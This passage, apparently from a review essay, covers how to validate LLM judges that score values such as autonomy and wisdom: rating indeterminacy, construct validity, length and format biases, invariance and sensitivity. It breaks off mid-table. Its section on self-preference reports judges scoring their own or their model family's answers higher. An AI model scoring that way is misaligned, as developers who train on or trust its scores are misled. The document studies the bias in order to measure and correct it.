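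The second critique objects to a policy of relocating households to mix ethnic groups. It argues that people have a right to choose where they live and that this autonomy is a "primary good". Cooper and colleagues describe the dispute as one about whether the position had already taken the loss of autonomy into account, though it looks like one about how important autonomy is. The two are hard to separate, since a rater who cares a great deal about autonomy may be less willing to believe that the position has allowed for its loss. Neither explanation could have been inferred from the scores alone.

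Cooper and colleagues conclude that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement among the raters than clashes over contentious philosophical conclusions did. They add that other raters might have produced different results, and four of the six raters are among the paper's five authors. The raters were also judging objections, which people can assess without sharing the values behind them. Rating moral helpfulness depends more on the rater's own values, so differences in values probably cause a larger share of the disagreement there.

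### Essentially contested concepts

The dispute about freedom resembles those that the philosopher W. B. Gallie described in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie argued that people disagree endlessly about how to use concepts such as democracy, art and social justice, and that argument does not settle these disputes even though each side can support its use with respectable arguments.

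Gallie required such a concept to express approval of an achievement that is complex, so that people can rank its parts differently, and open to revision as circumstances change. Each side also has to know that others contest its use of the term. Two further conditions separate a real contest from a confusion between two concepts with the same name. All sides must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

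Autonomy meets most of these conditions. People who say that advice respects someone's autonomy are usually praising it. Autonomy includes freedom from pressure, adequate information, reasoning for oneself and getting the help one asked for, and these parts can conflict. The eloquent answer does well if freedom from pressure comes first, because it puts no pressure on the student, but the plain answer does better if information and reasoning come first. *HumanAgencyBench* has a rule against handing over the final answer, which would favour reasoning for oneself if a designer applied it to moral advice. A critic could reply that an adult who asks for a recommendation should get one.

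It is doubtful that people who disagree about autonomy share an exemplar. The Greek word for autonomy described cities that made their own laws, and Immanuel Kant later used the idea for a will that gives itself the moral law. Someone who defends a patient's right to refuse treatment need not accept either as a model. Some disputes about autonomy may therefore involve two different concepts. If so, giving each concept its own name and score would end those disputes.

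Wisdom is a better candidate for scoring by comparison with an exemplar, because many people accept Socrates as one even though they disagree about whether his wisdom lay in knowing the limits of his knowledge, in questioning others or in how he lived. But Confucian and Buddhist traditions have their own exemplars, so a judge that scores answers for users worldwide cannot rely on a single one.

Autonomy and wisdom are difficult to score even if neither meets every condition. Competent people can rank the parts of either value differently without being mistaken, so there is no single correct score for "wisdom" until someone states a ranking. But an answer that lied to the student about the course rules would show poor respect for autonomy on any of the rankings above, and a judge that gave it a high score for autonomy would be wrong.

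### When more than one rating is acceptable

Researchers usually validate a judge using forced choice, where each rater picks one rating per text. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge when a rater considers several ratings reasonable. They compare forced choice with response sets, where the rater marks every rating they consider reasonable.

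In an invented case that illustrates the difference, an answer tells a student outright to report a friend and explains why. Experts and two LLM judges say whether the answer respects the student's autonomy. The judges' percentages come from asking each judge many times.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" in a set |
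|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Judge A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The forced choices depend on what raters do when they consider both options reasonable:

share choosing "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting both

Here f is the probability that someone who accepts both options picks "yes". Experts who accept both always pick "no", so their f is 0 and their share of "yes" answers is 20%. Judge B always picks "yes" when it accepts both, so its f is 1 and its share is 20% + 40% = 60%.

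Judge A matches the experts perfectly on forced choices but is off by 40 percentage points on response sets. The reverse is true of judge B. A developer who wants to keep any answer that at least half of the experts could reasonably call respectful would keep this one if they used the experts' response sets or judge B's, but would remove it if they used judge A's.

Forced choices cannot reveal this problem. The experts' 20% to 80% split could equally come from a panel in which 80% of people accept only "no". If a task does not tell raters how to choose when they accept more than one answer, infinitely many distributions of response sets (the answers each rater accepts) fit the same forced choices.

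An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, adds mistakes to the model:

forced choices = F × (E × θ)

θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful thought, E contains the probabilities of marking a different set by mistake, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set. In the worked case, E makes no changes and F contains the value of f. The model separates mistakes from considered views, but θ includes both different readings and different values. To tell those apart, researchers still have to ask raters for their reasons.

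Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges that ranked best on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with Guerdan and colleagues' method. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. The judges also differed widely on texts with two reasonable ratings. When a judge rated a summary as not fluent, it also treated "fluent" as a reasonable rating in an estimated 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge.

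On the same fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the proportion of texts that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have increased the error in that proportion by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results depend on two assumptions. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the people's response sets, using the range they had measured in the judges. They also used response sets to define good performance, which assumes that a rating is good if it is acceptable. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the rating format, and a developer who wants to know which option experts would pick if they had to pick one should still prefer judge A.

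Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to handle such cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". If that isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets. If they already have forced choices, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate F. A sample of 100 worked almost as well as complete information. The method applies only to scales with separate options, so it would suit *MoReBench*'s met/not met criteria better than a continuous scale.

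### Three accounts of validity

Response sets improve the comparison between a judge and a panel, but agreement with a panel does not show that a score measures a value. Psychologists have disagreed about what would show this. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts as foundations for testing what language models can do.

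Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. A score is valid if it varies as the network predicts. In the cheating case, the designer would have to write down the predictions in advance. The designer might predict that scores rise with the number of overlooked options an answer mentions and with the quality of the reasons students later give, but not with eloquence.

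Freiesleben illustrates the account with reasoning. Psychologists have a well-supported network that connects reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence and to other abilities such as working memory. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests or the theory would need revision, and the scores alone would not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

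The main objection comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who argues that networks identify few, if any, psychological terms unambiguously. He also argues that no correlation, however large, is enough to establish validity.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the score to the conclusions people draw from it. They held that each interpretation and use of a score needs its own argument, and Messick included the ethical consequences of using the score in that argument. To claim that one model gives more helpful moral advice than another on average, a developer might have to show that the judge's errors do not favour either model. To use the same score as a reward, the developer would also have to show that the judge stays accurate on the answers that training produces.

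Critics object that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to tell where anyone has established it. Freiesleben adds that the account is little help in working out what a construct such as morality is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about abstract constructs typically need a network to support them.

Borsboom's own account is the strictest, because it requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality rather than behave in ways that resemble them. Research into models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Defining a capability as the behaviour itself would not meet the causal requirement either, because a model's behaviour on one kind of task does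 not cause its behaviour on another.

This objection is weaker for value scores, which usually describe a text rather than a model's capability. If an answer offers an option between reporting and silence, that option is in the text, so a researcher can delete it and see whether the score falls. The causal account raises a different problem for the value objective in the cheating case. The judge never observes the effect on the reader, so that effect cannot cause the score, although the same features of the text might cause both. For wisdom, a defender of the causal account would also have to say which of the competing conceptions describes the real attribute.

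Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account because it defines a construct without requiring proof that it exists inside a model. In reply to Borsboom, Freiesleben argues that psychologists' networks may be too simple because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks. And if Borsboom's causes exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so a score that fits the network has passed at least a necessary test.

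The case is persuasive for a value whose meaning is unsettled, but a network does not settle the meaning. One designer may predict that autonomy scores fall when an answer recommends a course of action, while another may predict no change. Freiesleben accepts that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of the value. Writing down the network lets other people see which conception a score follows, but they can still reject that conception.

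Freiesleben also says the network account would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas if attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. Developers already train models on value scores, so they have reason to combine the two now.

### Whose ratings to use

Validating a judge also requires deciding whose ratings count as the standard. Suppose four teachers rate two answers from 0 to 9 for respecting autonomy. One answer bluntly tells a student to report a friend, and the teachers give it 2, 3, 8 and 9. The other cautiously lists arguments on both sides, and all four give it 6. The teacher who wrote the definition of autonomy gave the blunt answer 3.

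| Standard | Blunt answer | Cautious answer | What a judge's score would estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert (the teacher who gave 9) | 9 | 6 | How this teacher would rate the answer |
| Panel average | 5.5 | 6 | The average rating on this panel |
| Distribution of views | 2, 3, 8, 9 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | How opinion on this panel divides |
| Author of the concept | 3 | 6 | How well the answer fits the author's definition |

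A single expert is likely to apply one conception of the value throughout, but the ratings include that person's mistakes and quirks. Cooper's second look at her ratings suggests that an expert who serves as the standard should rate everything twice.

Averaging a panel's ratings reduces the effect of individual mistakes if enough people rate each text. But Epoch AI's totals imply that at least 782 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques have only one rating, so for more than half of the dataset the "average" is one person's opinion. When raters' values differ, averaging also affects what a model learns. In the example, a model trained on the average would learn to give the cautious answer, although half of the panel strongly prefers the blunt one.

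Keeping the whole distribution of experts' scores shows where they disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Three annotators with training in legal philosophy marked where each opinion stood on 14 dimensions, such as natural law versus legal positivism. Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.474. They were describing the judges' views, not their own, so experts can disagree often even when they only have to interpret a text.

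Zheng and colleagues kept all three labels because they considered the task partly subjective. Their default score was a model's average agreement with the individual annotators. They also tried a majority vote and a stricter rule that changed every label without unanimous support to "hard to say". Leading models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This suggests that the models can imitate a typical annotator, but it doesn't show which annotator was right about a disputed opinion.

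A distribution also describes only the people who supplied it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed argument-quality datasets, including 24 that keep individual labels, and found too little information about the annotators and too little social diversity among them. A developer who wants a reward also still has to turn the distribution into one number. Counting the teachers who gave at least 5 would favour the cautious answer, while counting those who gave at least 8 would favour the blunt one.

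A concept's author is often the best standard for scoring a newly defined value objective, because the author can say what the definition was supposed to mean. Nagl and colleagues used a similar standard when they compared their judge and reviewers with the person who had written each exam task. But the author has no special authority on whether the value is a good one. The teachers who gave the blunt answer 8 and 9 may reject the author's idea of autonomy and still agree that 3 is the right score under it.

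Authors make mistakes too, and their ratings may rely on ideas they never wrote down. One way to check is to ask other experts to predict the author's ratings from the written definition. If they can't, even after correcting their mistakes, the definition is probably incomplete, and a judge given the same definition will have to supply the missing parts itself.

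## Surface features and changes of substance

A researcher without trusted expert ratings can still test a judge by editing an answer and checking whether the score changes. People then need to agree only on whether the edit made the answer better, worse or no different in quality, not on how good the answer is.

### One edit to the style and one to the value

The eloquent answer to the student can lose its eloquence and keep everything else:

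> This is a hard question, because you care about your friend and about honesty. Friendship and integrity both matter a great deal. There is no easy answer. Take your time, listen to your conscience, and try to be kind whatever you decide.

Only the style has changed. The student can do as much, or as little, with this version as with the original.

The plain answer can lose something useful while its style stays the same. It ends by suggesting that the student ask "whether you would do the same if she were a stranger and, if not, why". An edited version ends like this:

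> Then it may help to remind yourself that you would do the same if she were a stranger.

The tone and most of the words are the same, but a check for favouritism has become a reassurance that may be false. A valid judge would leave the eloquent answer's score where it was and lower the plain answer's score. Suppose the judge does this instead:

| Edit | Score before | Score after | What a valid judge does |
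|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent answer rewritten in plain words | 6.9 | 5.2 | Keeps the score |
| Check for favouritism turned into a reassurance | 6.1 | 6.1 | Lowers the score |

This judge's score responds to the edit that changes only style, which it should ignore, but not to the edit that changes substance. Much of the original 6.9 apparently came from eloquence, which the test can show without human ratings of either answer.

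Whether an edit changes only style depends on the value objective. If the objective were "the answer comforts the reader", removing warm phrases would change the substance, and the score should fall. A surface feature is therefore a property of the text, such as length, format or fluency, that can change while the construct being scored stays the same.

### Length and format

Studies from 2023 found that judges strongly favoured long answers, and attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to style and length. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 audit of 21 judges, found almost no such preference for length. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The audit concludes that verbosity bias no longer deserves priority under standard pairwise prompts.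 However, it used only one prompt template and one measure, and it switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before giving a verdict.

Results are less uniform in experiments that lengthen the same answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often, scored −0.12. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added a fixed piece of harmless padding and measured an effect of 0.547 in a very small judge and roughly 0.13 in the strongest ones.

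Longer answers still do better with judges from 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all the answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight and scored 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. These figures probably overstate the bias, because the researchers did not vary length on its own. A longer medical answer may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the results came out, so it is unclear how much of the gain they would endorse.

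The audit and the medical study are compatible if current judges mostly ignore padding but give higher scores when the added text looks like content. Length could still inflate a value score, because an answer about the friend who cheated can add considerations that sound relevant but don't help the student decide, and a judge may count those as content.

Format had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. When two answers had the same content and one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare a sample of 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the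 size of the effect may have changed.

### Confident and emotional tone

Judges may also take confidence as a sign of competence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a 2025 benchmark of hiring decisions, tested this with confident and hedged versions of job interviews that had the same technical content. In a tiny sample, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged that 7 of 11 confident interviews showed at least a basic understanding of the subject, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and found that this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt. Under other prompting methods the shift ranged from almost nothing to 14 points, so the prompt can reduce this bias or make it worse.

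A bias towards confidence would be a problem when scoring moral advice, because an honest adviser often has reason to be unsure. A judge might mark the plain answer down for containing "you could" and "it may help".

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran twelve bias tests in October 2026 on seven LLM judges, five of them released that year, and on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. To separate bias from noise, they subtracted the changes that occur when a judge is given the same prompt again, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for rewording.

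The 2026 LLM judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They were less biased overall than the typed decision models, although the same prompts tended to mislead both. Emotional tone had the strongest effect on the typed models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Those models gave lower scores to emotional language, but the questions were about mathematics and science, where it is out of place. A judge might give higher scores to the same language in moral advice. Because a bias measured on one kind of text may reverse on another, a developer has to test for it on the texts the judge will score.

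### Answers from the judge's own family

It is harder to measure whether a judge favours its own writing, because a strong model may be right to rank its own answers first. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. Across all eight judges, the bias averaged +1.22 places. The table shows three of the judges, with the share of comparisons in which each ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

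| Judge | Rank bias | Own answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first, so the last column alone does not show that it is the most biased judge. Qwen ranked its own answers low because they were weak, but still slightly higher than the other judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by an average of 1.27 places, about as much as they favoured their own answers, although the family average includes those answers. Removing the rubric made no clear difference. The judges could not see who had written each answer, so hiding the names does not prevent the bias. Showing them the names reduced it by only 0.09 places.

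*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a judge can favour its own model family without knowing who wrote a text, because the family's text is more predictable to it. In a panel of four older open model families, judges gave candidates from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same candidates. Judges also assigned the tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' answers. The family effect shrank by 61% when the statistical model included this predictability. This is an association, but it offers a way to measure fluency as how closely a text resembles what the judge would have written.

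An experiment that removed differences in writing style supports this explanation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, then judge one another's choices. After the researchers controlled for quality and severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, judges favored their own choices by 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. But they still gave about 0.4 points more to a selection labeled "your own selection" than to one attributed to another language model, whoever had made it. Ansari and colleagues used model names instead, which judges perhaps do not reliably connect with themselves.

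Not every judge favours its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, nine favoured the other answer and three were close to neutral.

Precise criteria do not remove self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models, although such errors were rare and it judged 97% of the criteria correctly. On HealthBench, where the criteria require more judgment, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. It was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency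 referrals than for criteria about accuracy. The HealthBench judgments were compared with a majority vote of other LLM judges, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that scores for values may also be prone to it, because values resemble communication more than accuracy.

The practical damage varies. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found that judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. Correcting for this did not change the models' ranking, apparently because their scores were far enough apart.

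### Two conditions for a valid judge

All of these experiments make changes that should not affect the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., August 2026) argues that this tests only half of what validity requires, because a judge must also respond to changes of substance. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is unaffected by the colour of the wall or the time of day, but it is also unaffected by the temperature.

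Their definitions start from the correct verdict. An edit preserves the construct if the correct verdict stays the same, and changes the construct if the correct verdict changes. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on text x, and T(x) the text after edit T. A judge has construct validity if it meets two conditions:

J(x) = J(T(x)) for every construct-preserving edit

J(x) ≠ J(T(x)) for every construct-changing edit

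Real judges meet these conditions only some of the time, so Chen and colleagues measure how often. Invariance, S, and construct sensitivity, R, are probabilities over the texts and edits in a test:

S = P[J(x) = J(T(x))], for construct-preserving edits

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(T(x))], for construct-changing edits

The invented judge has S = 0 and R = 0 on the two edits to the student's answers. An edit's group does not depend on its size. Rewriting the whole eloquent answer preserved the construct, but changing a few words of the plain answer changed it.

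Neither S nor R limits the other. For any two values s and r between 0 and 1, we can define a judge that repeats its original verdict with probability s after a construct-preserving edit and gives a different verdict with probability r after a construct-changing one. No edit belongs to both groups, so the two rules never conflict, and this judge has S = s and R = r. S and R may well be related in real judges, but even perfect invariance doesn't guarantee any construct sensitivity.

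A single score that combines S and R can mislead. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, though neither applies the criterion. A high R is informative only if S is also high, so Chen and colleagues always report both. For a value score, it would also be sensible to check whether the score moved in the right direction, because R as defined counts any change, including a higher score for an answer that has become worse.

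### What seven judges noticed

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on scientific overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. Some of their edits widen the scope of a claim to cover more cases, while others make a stronger claim about the same cases.

The experiment would only compare models with one another if a language model decided which edits change the correct verdict. People therefore made that decision, while one family of models wrote the edits, another checked them and a third supplied the judges. Three annotators saw both versions of a sentence next to the evidence, without knowing which was edited, and said which claimed more than the evidence allowed. They agreed on 85.2% of pairwise comparisons across 478 items. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any type of edit with agreement below 75%, and kept only items where the majority confirmed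 the intended effect. That left 246 construct-changing and 96 construct-preserving edits.

The two types of edit that lengthened a sentence failed this test. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", contained claims of its own. One annotator also held that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it. The remaining construct-preserving edits altered format, register or word order, so the study's S does not cover length.

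To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a grade and applied their own cut-off to turn grades into verdicts. A stricter cut-off makes a judge more invariant but less sensitive. They chose a cut-off for each judge that kept invariance (S) at 0.90 or higher, so the average S of 0.945 across the seven judges is partly a product of the design. Average sensitivity (R) was 0.319, which means that judges held to this standard missed about two thirds of the changes in substance.

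They missed some types of edit more than others. The table below shows each type of edit on an invented sentence, "In this trial, the drug may have reduced pain in some older patients", and gives the average R for that type.

| Edit | Kind | Example of the change | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | "some" becomes "all" | 0.445 |
| Extend to another domain | Scope | "pain" becomes "pain and anxiety" | 0.445 |
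| Remove a condition | Strength | "In this trial" disappears | 0.379 |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Scope | "may have reduced" becomes "may reduce" | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | "older patients" becomes "patients" | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | "reduced" becomes "substantially reduced" | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 0.210 |

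R averaged 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. It was higher for scope with all seven judges, though the difference was only 0.003 for the least sensitive one. The two kinds of edit were similar in length, so the difference is not just due to judges overlooking smaller changes.

These judges did respond to substance, changing their verdict after 31.9% of the construct-changing edits and 5.5% of the construct-preserving ones. Most of them were small or inexpensive models, and their sensitivity varied widely, from an R of 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The leading models of late 2026 could therefore do considerably better than the average, but someone would have to run the test on them to find out.

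The paper's abstract presents a result about how instructions to be accurate affect scope and strength, and its conclusion refers to tests of combining several judges or several samples. The results section and appendix state that Chen and colleagues had run neither experiment. The proof implies that such remedies could raise S without raising R, but the study does not yet provide evidence that they do. The main finding has some support elsewhere. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites it alongside a study in which judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

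### From overclaiming to values

The definitions and the proof hold for any criterion, including values. A judge whose value scores are stable under every change of wording, format and order may still miss the edit that turns the student's check for favouritism into a reassurance.

The figure of 0.319 does not apply to judges of moral helpfulness. They may be less sensitive because they have no text to compare an answer with, whereas a judge of overclaiming can compare a sentence with its evidence. However, a whole missing piece of advice is easier to notice than a missing "may".

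The judges' weakness at noticing changes in how strongly something is worded might carry over to scoring values. Many values depend on small words like the ones these judges overlooked. The plain answer includes the sentence "You could also tell her what you know". If "could" becomes "must", the advice turns into an order, and anyone scoring respect for the student's autonomy should take that into account. A designer could test a judge on 50 edits of this kind before trusting its autonomy scores.

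People would first have to agree on what the edits do. Annotators agreed about most changes to scientific claims but disagreed about adding detail. People would disagree more about edits involving a contested value. Ethics teachers who rank the parts of autonomy differently would disagree about the "must" edit, and a rule like the 75% bar would remove it from the test. The method can therefore measure a judge's sensitivity to the agreed parts of a value, or to one author's explicit definition of it, but cannot determine what the value includes.

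### Labels that surface form can predict

Judges miss many changes in substance, yet they agree well with human labels. Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the labels. They trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, hedging words and short runs of characters, and tested them on five public datasets used to validate judges. One of these, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers. In the other four, the predictor has to pick which of two answers was labeled as better, so random guessing would be right half of the time.

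The surface predictors were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, which gives the paper's headline range of 55% to 67%. RewardBench's designers tried to remove one surface clue by making sure that preferred answers were generally no longer than rejected ones, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring length. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The predictors were least accurate on RM-Bench because it includes several styles of every answer, so style reveals little about which answer is preferred.

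Agreement with a set of labels is evidence about a judge only to the extent that it exceeds what surface form can achieve. Chen and colleagues call the available room validation power:

validation power = agreement that people reach − agreement that the best surface predictor reaches

If people matched a set's labels 80% of the time and a surface predictor matched them 67% of the time, only 13 points would remain for a judge to show that it understands the construct. A judge that scored 67% might be relying only on surface form. This example omits the correction for chance that Chen and colleagues apply to both figures.

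Some agreement with human votes is still informative. The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* matched 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's human votes, excluding ties. This is well above the surface predictor's 67.4%, so the judges probably used more than surface form. But the comparison also complicates that study's finding on length. If surface form predicts two thirds of the votes, and the judges mostly agree with the votes, surface form should predict many of the judges' verdicts too, perhaps through features other than length.

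Labels are least informative when they come from how someone produced the texts. Chen and colleagues examined a set in which each label recorded which side of a pair an answer had been written for, and surface form predicted 99.6% of the labels. Researchers could easily build a validation set for values the same way. For example, a developer might ask a model for 500 wise answers and 500 unwise ones, then label each answer with the request that produced it. If the wise answers are longer and contain more hedges, a judge can match almost every label by looking only for those features. The test would then not show whether the judge can recognize wisdom, even if every label is correct.

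Experts deliberately wrote poor, middling and good moral reasoning for *MoReBench*, which produced labels of a similar kind. Checking how well length alone separates the three levels would show how much that result can be trusted.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

Training on expert ratings may make a judge rely less on surface features. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt using LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated philosophical critiques. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, rate each critique with a single digit, and computed an expected score from the probabilities it assigned to the digits. They trained the model to assign more probability to the expert's rating, with partial credit for nearby digits because experts are themselves uncertain.

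The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways. In every split, the trained judge ranked the test critiques more accurately than the untrained one, and it closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. The untrained judge gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained judge scored none of the 100 that high.

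The obvious explanation is that the untrained model mistook the fluent, confident style of model-written text for quality. The researchers also suggest that the way they built LMCA contributed. They used judge models to filter the model-written critiques, so critiques that judges overrate were more likely to enter the dataset. They didn't filter the human-written critiques this way. They consider this selection fairly weak, and they selected against a different model, not Qwen 3.6-27B. Still, the gap between 29% and 10% may reflect how they chose the critiques as well as how models write. The gap is also based on about 17 critiques in one group and four in the other.

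To find out what the trained judge had learned, the researchers reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the reworded critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. The Mandarin results were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five splits. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so on one split they increased the passes through the data from three to twelve. The ranking error on that split's Mandarin critiques was 0.098 before training, 0.084 after three passes and 0.055 after twelve. Because three passes had already helped on that split, it remains open whether longer training would fix the two that got worse.

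The untrained model's ratings had also barely changed under rewriting, even though it gave top marks to more than a quarter of the worthless model-written critiques in the test set. Rewriting doesn't fix a bad argument, so a judge that overrates the argument can overrate every version of it. The researchers accept that their trained judge might also depend on cues that survive a paraphrase. Small edits that repair or break a critique's argument would test this more directly. To distinguish between the two explanations of the 29%, one could have a person and a model each write up the same worthless objections. Selection would then affect both versions equally, and any remaining difference in score would come from the writing.

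## Whether a judge tells one value from another

Developers often have a judge score several values at once. They may then claim that a new model is more compassionate than the old one and just as honest. The claim fails if the judge's compassion and honesty scores measure the same thing.

Suppose the judge in the cheating case also rates honesty (the answer leaves no false impression) and compassion (the answer responds to how hard this is for the student). If the eloquent answer makes a good overall impression, both scores may rise, even though eloquence doesn't make an answer more honest. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on human raters from as early as 1920, and has its judges score one criterion at a time to avoid the effect.

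### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two of Jacobs and Wallach's components of validity bear on whether a judge tells one value from another. Convergent evidence shows that measures of the same value correlate, and discriminant evidence shows that they correlate more strongly than measures of different values do. Convergent evidence is weak without discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that if two mathematics benchmarks correlate as highly with a history quiz as with each other, we can't tell whether they measure mathematical skill or a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

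Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three LLM judges rate the models' answers on five traits. Across the 25 models, the human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.63 for guardedness, 0.59 for responsiveness, 0.55 for boldness, 0.53 for verbosity and 0.25 for deference. Deference, which includes withholding judgment, is arguably the closest of the five to a value. With only 25 models, the true correlation for deference could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6.

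Contreras also had the models describe themselves in a questionnaire. For responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that two measures based on language models can agree because of something that doesn't affect people's ratings.

### Two values, scored in two ways

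In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, that shows both kinds of evidence together. Each combination of trait and method has its own row and column. In the invented matrix below, an LLM judge and a panel of experts have scored the same 200 answers for honesty and compassion. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Judge: honesty | Judge: compassion | Experts: honesty | Experts: compassion |
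|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: honesty | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: compassion | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
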